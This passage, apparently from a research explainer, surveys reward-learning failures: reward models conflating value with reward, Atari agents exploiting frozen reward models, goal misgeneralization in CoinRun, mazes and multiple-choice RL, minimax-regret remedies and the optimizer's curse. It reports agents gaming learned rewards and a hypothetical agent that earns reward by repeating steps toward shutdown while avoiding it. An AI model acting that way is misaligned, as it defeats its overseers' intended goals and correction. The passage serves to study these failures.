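For ε = 1/100, the right-hand side is about 1.01. The trip to the terminal state carries a penalty of 1, so it is worth making only if M exceeds 1. So when the wait is long, the usual method fails in nearly every version of the example where the trip is worth making.

The person in this argument knows the true value of every state and answers sensibly. The error comes from the reward model's assumption about what the answers mean, so more data or more careful people would not remove it.

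The proof depends on each clip being a single step. Marklund and colleagues expect the reward model to learn a mixture of reward and value from longer clips, and severe misalignment to follow, but they do not prove this.

### The agent on the ladder

The best-known illustration comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), in which Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games without giving them the score. The agents first imitated recordings of expert play, then maximized the output of a reward model that learned from up to 6,800 comparisons between clips about 1.7 seconds long.

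To test the reward models, the team froze those from the most successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the real score fell sharply.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues describe a video in which an agent trained on the frozen model has a high predicted reward as it climbs the ladder, then stays on the top rung indefinitely. The agent can return to the top rung any number of times but can complete the level only once. In Private Eye, the agent walks back and forth under a window where a suspect is hiding instead of jumping up to catch him.

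This behavior resembles the three-state example, but human foresight probably did not cause it. In most of the experiments a program, which has no foresight, chose between the clips by their true game score, and the team's account of the frozen models suggests that those also learned from the program's choices. Ibarz and colleagues point instead to the reward models' imprecision about when a reward occurred. If a clip shows the agent climbing the ladder and then taking the key, the label does not indicate which action earned the points, so the model may credit both. A reward model can therefore learn to reward means even when the labels are based only on ends.

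The team's experiments with human labels are closer to the theory. The contractors had instructions to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but they preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This produced what the team calls "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behavior. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than scoring, so letting the ball drop was sometimes worthwhile for the agent because the restart offered an easy hit.

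Human labels led to clearly worse play than the program's labels in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Conflation does not explain the whole gap. The contractors mislabeled between 5% and 10% of the comparisons, and mistakes at that rate are especially damaging in Montezuma's Revenge. They also penalized the character's death, though the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Beamrider, human labels worked better than the program's, and the team thinks the contractors' implicit hints about good play probably helped.

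Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. If labeling continued during training, labelers soon saw clips of the new behavior and rated them poorly. People can therefore correct a reward model that confuses means with ends, as long as they keep checking the agent's behavior and can recognize what is wrong with it. The problem was easy to recognize in games with a visible score, but an agent that exploits a learned reward for other reasons may be harder to catch.

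### Which tasks are at risk

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make a task sensitive to conflation:

- Some states have high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Other states have high value and reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

Their main theorem covers only the three-state example, and they leave a general version to future work. They also think their definition is probably too strict for real reward functions, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The 6% threshold therefore applies only to one small model and can't be taken as a tolerance for real systems.

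The agent's horizon also matters. In the worked example, the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited run. Many training algorithms instead use a discount factor γ, which multiplies the weight of reward by γ for each step of delay. With the +1 bonus and γ = 0.9, an agent in the instrumental state would get a discounted total of 10 by staying and about 20 by always moving, so it moves. With γ = 0.99, the totals are 100 for staying and about 41 for moving, so it stays. Moving brings an immediate reward followed by a long wait, and a higher γ gives more weight to the bonuses the agent would miss during that wait.

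The paper gives two hypothetical cases outside games. One is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often treat the disorder by asking a patient to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for perhaps a minute at first and then for longer. If a reward model learns from comparisons between transcripts of professional therapy, it will probably reward short periods of resistance, because they are progress towards a cure. A cured patient stops coming, so the reward ends. The AI therapist might therefore keep asking for short periods and never build up to the longer ones that a cure requires. A responsible company would notice this and fix it, but the system might then settle on some other intermediate step.

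The other case concerns shutdown. The usual argument is that an agent will resist being switched off because staying on is a means to achieving its goal. Marklund and colleagues describe a different mechanism. If people want the agent to shut down, then steps towards shutdown have high value, and a conflated reward function rewards those steps. The agent could then earn the most reward by staying on and repeating them, even if survival itself is not rewarded. This requires steps that the agent can repeat without shutting down, and the paper offers no experiment in which it occurs.

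### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Agents have long exploited hand-written rewards for progress. Marklund and colleagues recall a boat-racing agent whose designers rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent drove in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, instead of completing the lap. Another agent, learning to ride a bicycle, was rewarded for moving closer to its destination and learned to circle it at varying distances.

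Designers call such bonuses reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add them without changing which policy is best. The designer first gives every state a number Φ(s), its potential. This can be any function of the state, though a good one reflects how promising the state is. When the agent goes from state s to state s′, it receives its normal reward plus

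F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gets a bonus for entering a promising state and pays it back on leaving. Over a whole run, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Only the potential of the starting state remains, which the agent's choices cannot affect. Every policy gains or loses the same amount from the hints, so their ranking stays the same. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that, without discounting, the bonuses around any closed loop add up to zero, so driving in circles earns nothing extra.

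In the three-state example with no discounting, if the instrumental state has a potential of 1 and the others 0, the agent gets +1 on arriving at the instrumental state, nothing extra for staying and −1 on leaving. The average reward is still −1 for staying and 19/102 for the full cycle. A potential of 1,000 would be equally safe. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 1, the agent gets 0.99 on arriving and −0.01 for every further step there. Over an endless stay, the discounted penalties exactly cancel the arrival bonus.

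*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts direct shaping, which rewards the agent for how good its state is, with potential-based shaping, which rewards it for an improvement. Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential-based form is necessary when the designer knows nothing more about the environment, because any other bonus on transitions will change the best policy in some environment.

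Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares an agent that receives potential-based bonuses with one that receives none but starts with the potentials built into its value estimates. The two agents make the same updates throughout learning. The bonuses therefore act as a first guess that experience can correct, not as a goal. The figure of 18.6 for the instrumental state is likewise useful as a starting estimate, but it makes the agent fail when it is used as the reward.

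If the designer uses V\* itself as the potential, the shaped reward becomes, on average and up to a constant, the advantage of each action, which measures how the action compares with the best one available. In the worked example, moving always has an advantage of 0, while staying in the instrumental state has one of about −1.19. So a reward model that learned advantages would be safe, unlike one that learned values. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Knox and colleagues that supports this for exact advantages. But when the learned reward only approximated the advantage, agents did poorly in several test environments.

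Potential-based shaping requires the designer to know which part of the reward is the hint. Human choices reflect both a person's goal and their view of how to reach it, so someone has to separate the two before using it.

### Learning the goal and the beliefs separately

Marklund and Van Roy propose to build the bootstrapped return into the learning process. The system learns two functions, r and V, and predicts choices from both:

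P(the person prefers A to B) = σ( [reward in A + V(end of A)] − [reward in B + V(end of B)] )

The agent then uses only r as its reward function. V accounts for the person's expectations about what will follow each clip. In chess, for example, a person may often choose clips that end soon after the capture of the opponent's queen. The system should attribute those choices to a high V for the resulting positions and reserve r for winning.

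Whether this works depends on the clips. If two clips end in the same state, V cancels, and any preference must come from reward. If two one-step clips start in the same state, the reward cancels, and the answers depend only on V. So changing the formula would not help with the one-step comparisons in the earlier proof. The system also needs clips that take different routes.

The person's expectations can be wrong. Suppose someone watches a robot on a grid and wrongly believes it can leave by the left edge and reappear on the right, next to a treasure. They will prefer clips in which the robot goes left. A system that assumes choices follow advantages, and that the person understands the grid, will infer a large reward at the left edge. The bootstrapped-return model instead represents the false belief in V, so the inferred reward stays at the treasure.

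Marklund and Van Roy prove this by assuming that some reward function expresses the person's preferences about the long-run future, and that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. Then some pair of functions r and V fits the person's choices, and the r in any pair that fits expresses what the person really wants. In its basic form, the theorem also assumes that the person expects a clip's effects to fade eventually, which is more plausible for a robot walking around a grid than for an irreversible accident.

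They tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid with two simulated people who both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner. One understood the grid. The other believed that the robot could pass through the walls and come out on the opposite side, and so valued all the corners highly because each seemed close to the goal. The system recovered the same reward function from both people's choices. When the two clips in a pair never ended in the same state, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when differences in V were larger, and faster when paired clips shared a final state.

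Fifteen thousand comparisons is a large number for 25 squares, although a neural network might need fewer because it could share information between similar states, which this experiment did not allow. The simulated people also chose exactly as the model assumes, so the result shows that the method can recover a goal from such choices, but not whether real people choose this way.

The model can still work if they don't. It works if people ignore the future entirely, since V can then be zero everywhere, or if they choose by advantage and understand the environment. It fails if they choose by advantage and have false beliefs about the environment, because those beliefs then become part of r. This exception may be important, because Marklund and colleagues cite experiments by Ho and colleagues in which people's feedback often reflected how good an action was compared with the best one, which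 is close to advantage. However, those experiments used rewards and punishments, and people comparing clips may behave differently.

Marklund and Van Roy also assume that the person's reward depends on states the person can observe. In practice, a person may see only part of what the agent did and prefer a clip that merely looks better. The bootstrapped-return model accounts for mistaken beliefs about what comes after a clip, but it has no term for what the person did not see during the clip.

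## Proxies that training cannot tell from the goal

A reward function that confuses means with ends is wrong during training, so close inspection could reveal the mistake. But an agent can also learn the wrong objective from a reward function that is correct in every training situation. This can happen when pursuing a proxy earns the same rewards as pursuing the intended goal throughout training. The rewards then don't favor learning one over the other, and the difference shows only when the agent meets a situation where the two conflict.

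*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from labels that are always accurate. The agent might learn to predict whether the code is correct, or to predict which label a human engineer would give. Both rules are perfect in training, but they give different answers for code that the engineer would misjudge.

### Distinguishing a wrong goal from a breakdown

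Mikulik's maze with red exit doors was a thought experiment. Three years later, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) reported the first experiments in which trained agents behaved this way and proposed a formal definition. An agent trained on a reward function R misgeneralizes its goal if, in a new environment, it gets low reward under R but still acts capably and appears to optimize a different reward function, R′. An agent that gets low reward because it gets stuck or moves at random has a capability failure instead.

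To tell the two apart, the definition compares two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes. One is that the path comes from an agent pursuing some goal. The other is that it comes from a "device", which follows a fixed rule and has no goal. Nobody knows in advance which goal or which rule it might be, so each explanation averages over many candidates:

p_agent(τ) = Σ over R of P(τ | an agent pursuing R) × prior probability of R

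p_device(τ) = Σ over d of P(τ | device d) × prior probability of d

These sums are the agent mixture, p_agent, and the device mixture, p_device. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agent is greater than p_device on average over its paths.

Langosco and colleagues tested the formula on a 20 × 20 grid, using paths generated by rules they wrote instead of by trained agents. Each device could react only to the kind of square directly ahead of it, so no device could easily account for paths that run straight to one distant square from any starting point, whereas an agent with that square as its goal could. The formula gave a 0.9999 probability of an agent both for paths to the real goal and for paths to the square where the goal used to be. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route, the probability was 0.07.

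The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and sensible prior probabilities for goals are hard to choose. For video games, the team instead proposed a plausible proxy and checked whether the agent's behavior fitted it. The definition also does not specify what counts as low reward, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also require that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. Otherwise, they would call the result a capability failure. Their definition applies to any learning system, whether or not it represents a goal internally or has desires. Evidence of goal misgeneralization therefore shows that a system behaves as if it wants the proxy, but not whether it wants the proxy in any stronger sense.

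### Two conditions that leave the outcome open

Langosco and colleagues identify two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization:

1. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust capabilities. Otherwise, agents tend to memorize sequences of actions and break down when anything changes.
2. There must be a proxy that correlates with the intended objective in training and comes apart from it in the new environment.

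Almost every realistic task meets the first condition, and proxies are common in complex environments. However, the two conditions do not guarantee that an agent learns a proxy, because the intended objective fits the training rewards too. Which one the agent learns depends mostly on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to find some solutions before others. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favor proxies that depend on simpler features than the intended objective, or that give more frequent feedback.

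A small mathematical model shows how training can settle such a tie. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, consider a system that follows policy i with probability wᵢ, where training can change only these probabilities. Each probability depends on a score ηᵢ, and a higher score makes the policy more likely. If rᵢ is the average reward of policy i and r̄ is the average for the whole system, training changes the score at the rate

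dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

Any policy that earns less than the best one eventually disappears. But suppose the intended policy and a proxy both earn the maximum reward, and the system starts with a 30% chance of following the intended policy and 60% of following the proxy. The difference rᵢ − r̄ is the same for both, so the proxy's score initially rises twice as fast because it starts out twice as likely. Training therefore increases whatever advantage one policy had at the start, even though both earn the same reward. Training a real network also changes the policies themselves, so this is only a simplified account of how inductive bias might work.

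### Coins, cheese, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues adapted several games from Procgen, a set of arcade-style games with automatically generated levels. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the level. The standard training run used 100,000 different levels and 200 million time steps.

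The team then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided obstacles and traveled to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. The training levels had varied in many ways, but the coin was always at the end, so training could not distinguish "get the coin" from "go right".

The agent still collected many coins because they were often in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The researchers suggest that the trained agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent also kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in view behind it. A 59% success rate looks like an obvious failure only when compared with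 how often an agent that ignores coins would succeed, which is why the missing definition of "low reward" matters.

In a second game, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the team moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. The team also trained mice with the cheese at random positions within a region around the corner. As this region grew, the mice became better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the team, because location was now an imperfect guide to the cheese even in training.

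A third experiment removed position as a clue. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 102 trials where the red line did not block the way, it went to the gem 89% of the time. The training rewards did not determine whether color or shape mattered, so choosing the gem was a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines.

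The fourth game, Keys and Chests, rewarded the agent for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. Test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen. The agent treated keys as an end in themselves, although the reward function did not. It may have learned to do so because collecting keys was correlated with opening chests in training and gave more frequent feedback. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a milder attraction to keys in a language-model agent, which picked up a key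 that opened nothing in 17% of runs.

### Different proxies in the policy and the critic

The CoinRun agent had a policy, or actor, and a critic, which shared an image-processing network but had separate output layers. Training used PPO, so the critic did not choose the agent's moves. Because the critic is a fast evaluation, Langosco and colleagues could examine whether the evaluation and the agent's behavior had gone wrong in the same way.

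They first averaged the critic's output over 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The critic was supposed to forecast reward, which came only from the coin. But its output was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

The team also mapped which pixels most influenced the score, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. This evidence is weaker because such maps are hard to interpret. The team accepted that the coin might still have some effect.

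The critic made this mistake because, in training, the coin was always within reach when the end wall was in view, so a high forecast was correct every time. Training never included an end wall without a coin, so the critic had no examples from which to learn that the wall by itself brought no reward.

To test whether the policy had learned to seek whatever the critic scored highly, the team changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it. The critic's score peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually was in training, so a policy that sought high scores should have stopped there. The agent instead passed through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

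The policy had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the end wall. Langosco and colleagues call the policy's objective a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They conclude that the policy and the critic have different inductive biases. The policy also had no practice at stopping during training, because each level ended at the coin.

This result limits what an evaluation can reveal about an agent's goals. Someone who examined only this critic would wrongly predict that the agent stops at the wall. Correcting the critic might not correct the agent either. Langosco and colleagues note that such differences could cause goal misgeneralization even when the critic has learned the true value function. A policy trained with a perfect critic could still learn "move right", because a perfect critic would have encouraged moving right in every training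 level.

However, whether the policy acts independently of the critic depends on the agent's design. A planner that used the same critic to choose among imagined results would presumably prefer to stop at the wall, because the critic's proxy would determine its behavior. Both agents would miss the coin but end up in different places. The evidence comes from one game, one training algorithm and one type of network, so it shows that an evaluation and a policy can diverge from each other, but not how often they do.

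### Two cases from language models

Goal misgeneralization can occur without a game or even a reward. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, with ten example conversations about evaluating arithmetic expressions. Each expression had exactly two unknown variables, and the computer in the examples asked for both values before giving the answer. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user replied.

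The prompt told the model to give the value once it knew all the variables, so it had been told the correct behavior. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. That goal and the intended one call for the same behavior in every example in the prompt. The term "goal" applies even if the model was simply copying the form of the examples, because their definition covers any behavior that performs some other task well.

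Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a closer counterpart to CoinRun. They turned school mathematics problems into four-option multiple-choice questions and trained language models on them by reinforcement learning. In one version, the correct answer was always option A. The rewards were all accurate, but a model could earn them either by solving the problems or by choosing A.

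The team then tested the models on 135 new problems with the correct answers in random positions. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about the same as guessing. It got about 67% right when trained on shuffled options. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, though they were trained with the same rewards. The same ambiguity in training therefore led some models to the proxy and others to the intended goal.

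The models' written working helps to show that this was more than a loss of ability. In about 29% of its test answers, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached the correct number in its working and then chose the wrong option, so it could do the mathematics at least in those cases. Shah and colleagues' definition requires this kind of evidence. After training with shuffled options, the model made this error in 0.2% of its answers.

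### What determines the goal an agent learns

The 2022 experiments showed that agents can learn proxies but gave no way to predict which ones. Brown and Young (2026) studied this question in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using many agents instead of a few examples. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained some of them again with a different object. In the main analysis, they tested each of 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 trials per pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

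Nothing in training required the agents to have consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects. To see if they did, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(the agent reaches A before B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ turns the difference into a probability, as it did in the model of human choices. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. The scores correctly identified the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents' behavior in new situations was therefore fairly orderly, which makes it more plausible to describe them as having misplaced goals than as breaking down.

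Shape usually influenced these preferences more than color did. In the earlier experiment, the agent instead followed color, choosing the yellow gem over the red line. Both teams used networks of the same general type, so the preference may depend on the particular objects, colors or training details. Neither result is a safe basis for a general rule about which features an agent will follow.

Brown and Young also developed a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. In its simplest form, an object's score is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the goal object's score to a fixed level and divides the increase among the object's features according to how readily the network learns each one. Suppose the fixed level is 1 and the network learns shape four times as readily as color. Training on a red cross then gives 0.8 to "cross" and 0.2 to "red".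 The table shows what happens if the same agent next trains on a red ring.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Red ring only | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.36 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

At the start of the second stage, the red ring already scores 0.2 for being red, so training adds only the missing 0.8, with 0.16 going to "red" and 0.64 to "ring". The value of "cross" does not change because no cross appears in that stage. The final agent scores the red cross at 1.16 and the red ring at 1, so it would usually choose its old goal over the new one if it met both.

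The numbers are invented, but Brown and Young found the same patterns in their agents. Values from the first stage persisted after the second, features shared by both goals became stronger, and existing values made it harder for new ones to form. Their full model uses 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, so order may have had a fairly small effect overall. They trained only one agent for each training history and used one type of network. It is uncertain whether the same arithmetic applies to language models.

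Barzdukas and colleagues showed that a language model can be constructed to generalize much worse than this. They first trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters. Alice answered questions labeled "Distribution: A" correctly and refused those labeled "Distribution: B", and Bob did the reverse. Apart from the labels, the questions were identical. The model learned to answer as each character about half the time, and its accuracy was 40% on both sets.

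The team then used reinforcement learning on the A questions alone, rewarding correct answers. The model began to answer as Alice nearly every time. Its accuracy on A rose to 63%, and its accuracy on B fell to zero. Training on B questions had the reverse effect. Accuracy fell because training had selected a character that refused to give the answers. The model had not forgotten them, because the questions were the same.

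This result comes from an artificial system in which Barzdukas and colleagues chose the characters, taught them to the model and added labels indicating which behavior to use. They present the experiment as proof that such failures are possible and do not claim that natural failures closely resemble it. The experiment shows that a model can improve at a task in training while losing all its performance on that task elsewhere.

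### More varied training as a remedy

The most direct remedy is to train the agent in situations where the proxy and the goal call for different actions. This worked well in CoinRun. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels (about 2,000 of 100,000), the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in the test. Randomizing the coin's position in more levels helped further.

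The proportion of such levels needed varies by game, so two percent is not a general threshold. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied this proportion in three similar grid games. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents needed about 10% in two of the games and 1% in the third.

Their theory explains why a small proportion of levels where the proxy and the goal disagree may fail to rule out the proxy. Suppose that every level has a maximum total reward of 1, and that the two disagree in a fraction α of the training levels. A policy that pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. Training never finds a perfectly optimal policy. If it may stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best, and α is no greater than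 ε (for example, α = 2% and ε = 5%), it may stop at the proxy policy. That policy may do very badly after deployment if the proxy and the goal disagree in most of the levels there.

#### Searching for high regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore propose training on the levels where the agent does worst compared with what is possible. This shortfall is its regret:

regret of policy π in level θ = best possible reward in θ − reward of π in θ

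The agent is then trained to minimize its largest regret over all levels, an objective known as minimax regret. An agent that ignores the cheese and runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is in the corner, but high regret when it is elsewhere. The search will therefore keep choosing levels with the cheese elsewhere until the agent learns to go to the cheese. Rare levels count as much as common ones because the objective depends on the largest regret rather than the average.

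The guarantee follows directly if the agent can see which level it is in. A single policy can then play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore on average over any mixture of levels it meets later.

In practice, a program has to find the high-regret levels and estimate how well an ideal agent would do in them. The team tested one method that replays difficult levels and another that also edits them to make similar ones. In the game with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked when only 1% of the original levels distinguished the proxy from the goal. The editing method did best when the team supplied the exact maximum reward for each level. It then generalized well in all three games at every nonzero proportion tested, down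 to 1 in 100,000.

For most tasks, nobody knows the exact maximum reward. The editing method did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests when it estimated the maximum from the agent's best result so far in each level. High rewards are hard to reach by chance when chests are scarce, so this estimate can be much too low. The agent's regret then looks small in the levels where it needs more practice.

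#### The need to foresee what will change

Minimax regret does not require anyone to know which levels are important, but its guarantee covers only levels that the training system can produce. If the level generator cannot move the coin, no search will find a level where "go right" fails. When none of the original levels separated the proxy from the goal, the editing method could succeed only if its edits could create levels that did. Someone therefore still has to let the relevant feature vary, even if they do not know why it matters.

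Designers can easily miss such a feature. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent got a point for each apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned no points but destroyed a monster on contact. The team trained it in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In tests of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200. Longer training episodes were a simple fix, but the designers would have had to realize that episode length mattered, since the rules and objects were the same in training and testing.

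Outside games, many more features stay constant in training. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a woman's social life. If she always met her friends in restaurants, booking restaurants and arranging the meetings she wanted would look the same in the training data. A team collecting data in 2019 could have varied the restaurants, friends and times without thinking to include a year when she would want video calls.

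Dates are difficult because an agent in use always meets later dates than those in its training. Barzdukas and colleagues built a model from three characters, which answered questions labeled with years up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused any later ones. Training on 2025 questions made the model answer those, and further training on 2026 questions made it answer those too, but its accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout. Regular updates with recent data therefore corrected each failure only after it had appeared. They suggest including fewer clues about the date in training tasks, which avoids having to predict the future but works only if the task does not need the date.

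Adding variety later may not undo what an agent has already learned. Mishra and colleagues trained their models for 200 more steps with shuffled answers. Some models recovered, but others kept choosing A too often. In two of the runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model still chose A for about 84% of a small set of general-knowledge questions. This agrees with Brown and Young's finding that early values can persist when later training gives no reason to abandon them.

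#### Asking which goal was meant

Another approach is to keep several possible goals open and ask a person to choose when they conflict. Armstrong and colleagues tried this in CoinRun. Their agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without reward, and their algorithm produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person looked at an example image for each and picked the coin. After further training on that reward function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. An agent that pursued the average of the two reward functions, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%.

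The person only had to recognize the right goal after the coins had moved, and did not need to anticipate the change. But the agent needed images from the new environment before it could form the two candidate goals, and one of them had to be correct. The algorithm is also proprietary, so the result is harder for others to check. Shah and colleagues warn that a system that takes an action only if it is consistent with all its candidate goals may be too cautious to be useful, because almost any action will conflict with at least one goal in a large set.

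Both remedies also need a reliable judgment in the unfamiliar case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward function is correct in levels where the proxy and the goal conflict, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases. If the reward function also rewarded reaching the end of a level without the coin, the search would find no regret in an agent that ran past the coin.

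## How choosing the highest-scoring plan selects errors

A fast evaluation can mislead an agent even without a wrong proxy or a confusion of means and ends. Suppose its errors average out to zero. An agent that scores many plans and picks the highest should still expect that plan to turn out worse than its score, because overrated plans are more likely to score highest. It would have no reason to expect this if it scored only one plan.

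### The optimizer's curse

In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), Smith and Winkler studied this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. In their simplest case, three projects are each worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so on average the client expects 0.85 from a project worth 0. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives the everyday example of choosing a checkout lane that turns out slower than expected.

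The result doesn't depend on normal errors. Let x be a plan's true value and s its score, and suppose that each score equals the true value on average, whatever the true values are. Call the plan that the agent chooses c and the plan that is really best b. The agent chose c, so c's score is at least as high as b's. And b is really best, so c's true value is no higher than b's. Subtracting gives

x(c) − s(c) ≤ x(b) − s(b)

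The true values alone determine which plan is b, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side therefore averages zero or less, and its average is below zero if the agent sometimes picks a worse plan.

The disappointment is smaller when the plans' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, report that with a gap of 1 between the true values of successive projects, the analyst picks the best project 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen project's value by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error. With a gap of 3, the average overestimate falls to 0.07.

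When plans differ in value, selection picks out good plans as well as lucky scores. Take ten plans whose true values and errors are all independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is the sum of a value and an error, so its variance is 2. The highest of ten standard normal draws averages 1.54, and the winning plan's score therefore averages 1.54 × √2, or about 2.2. If true values have mean μ and variance σ², and errors have mean 0 and variance τ², the expected true value of a plan with score s is

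E[x | s] = μ + (s − μ) × σ²/(σ² + τ²)

In this example the fraction is one half, so the winning plan is worth about 1.1, half of what the agent expects. Choosing it is still better than choosing at random, which would give a plan worth 0, though a perfect evaluation would find one worth 1.54.

An agent that knew these variances could halve every score, which would remove the disappointment without changing the winner. The exaggeration affects the decision only if the agent compares the winner with something it evaluates differently. For example, an agent that takes scores at face value would turn down a guaranteed 1.5 for a plan worth 1.1.

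### When selection makes the choice worse

An agent's evaluation will usually be less reliable for plans that don't resemble its training. Suppose an agent has 100 familiar plans, whose true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it scores them exactly. It also has 100 novel plans, whose true values have mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and it scores them with an error of mean 0 and standard deviation 3.

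The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the best familiar plan is worth about 2.5 and scores the same. For novel plans, the variance of the scores is 1 + 9 = 10, and their standard deviation is 3.16. The best-looking novel plan scores

−2 + 2.51 × 3.16 ≈ 5.9

Only a tenth of the variance in these scores comes from true value, so by the formula above this plan is worth

−2 + (5.9 + 2)/10 ≈ −1.2

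The agent chooses a novel plan more than 99% of the time and gets about −1.2, when it could have gotten 2.5. It would do slightly better by picking at random from all 200 plans, which are worth −1 on average.

This agent does worse when it has more plans to choose from. If it had only one plan of each kind, the plan it chose would be worth about −0.35 on average. The table shows what a given score means when half of all plans are novel.

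| Score | Share of plans with this score that are familiar | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | −0.37 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 11% | −1.01 |
| 4 | 1% | −1.37 |
| 6 | almost none | −1.20 |

At low scores, a higher score suggests a better plan. Between 1 and 4, a higher score increasingly indicates that the plan is novel, and novel plans are usually bad. Someone who checked the evaluation on ordinary plans would find no fault in it.

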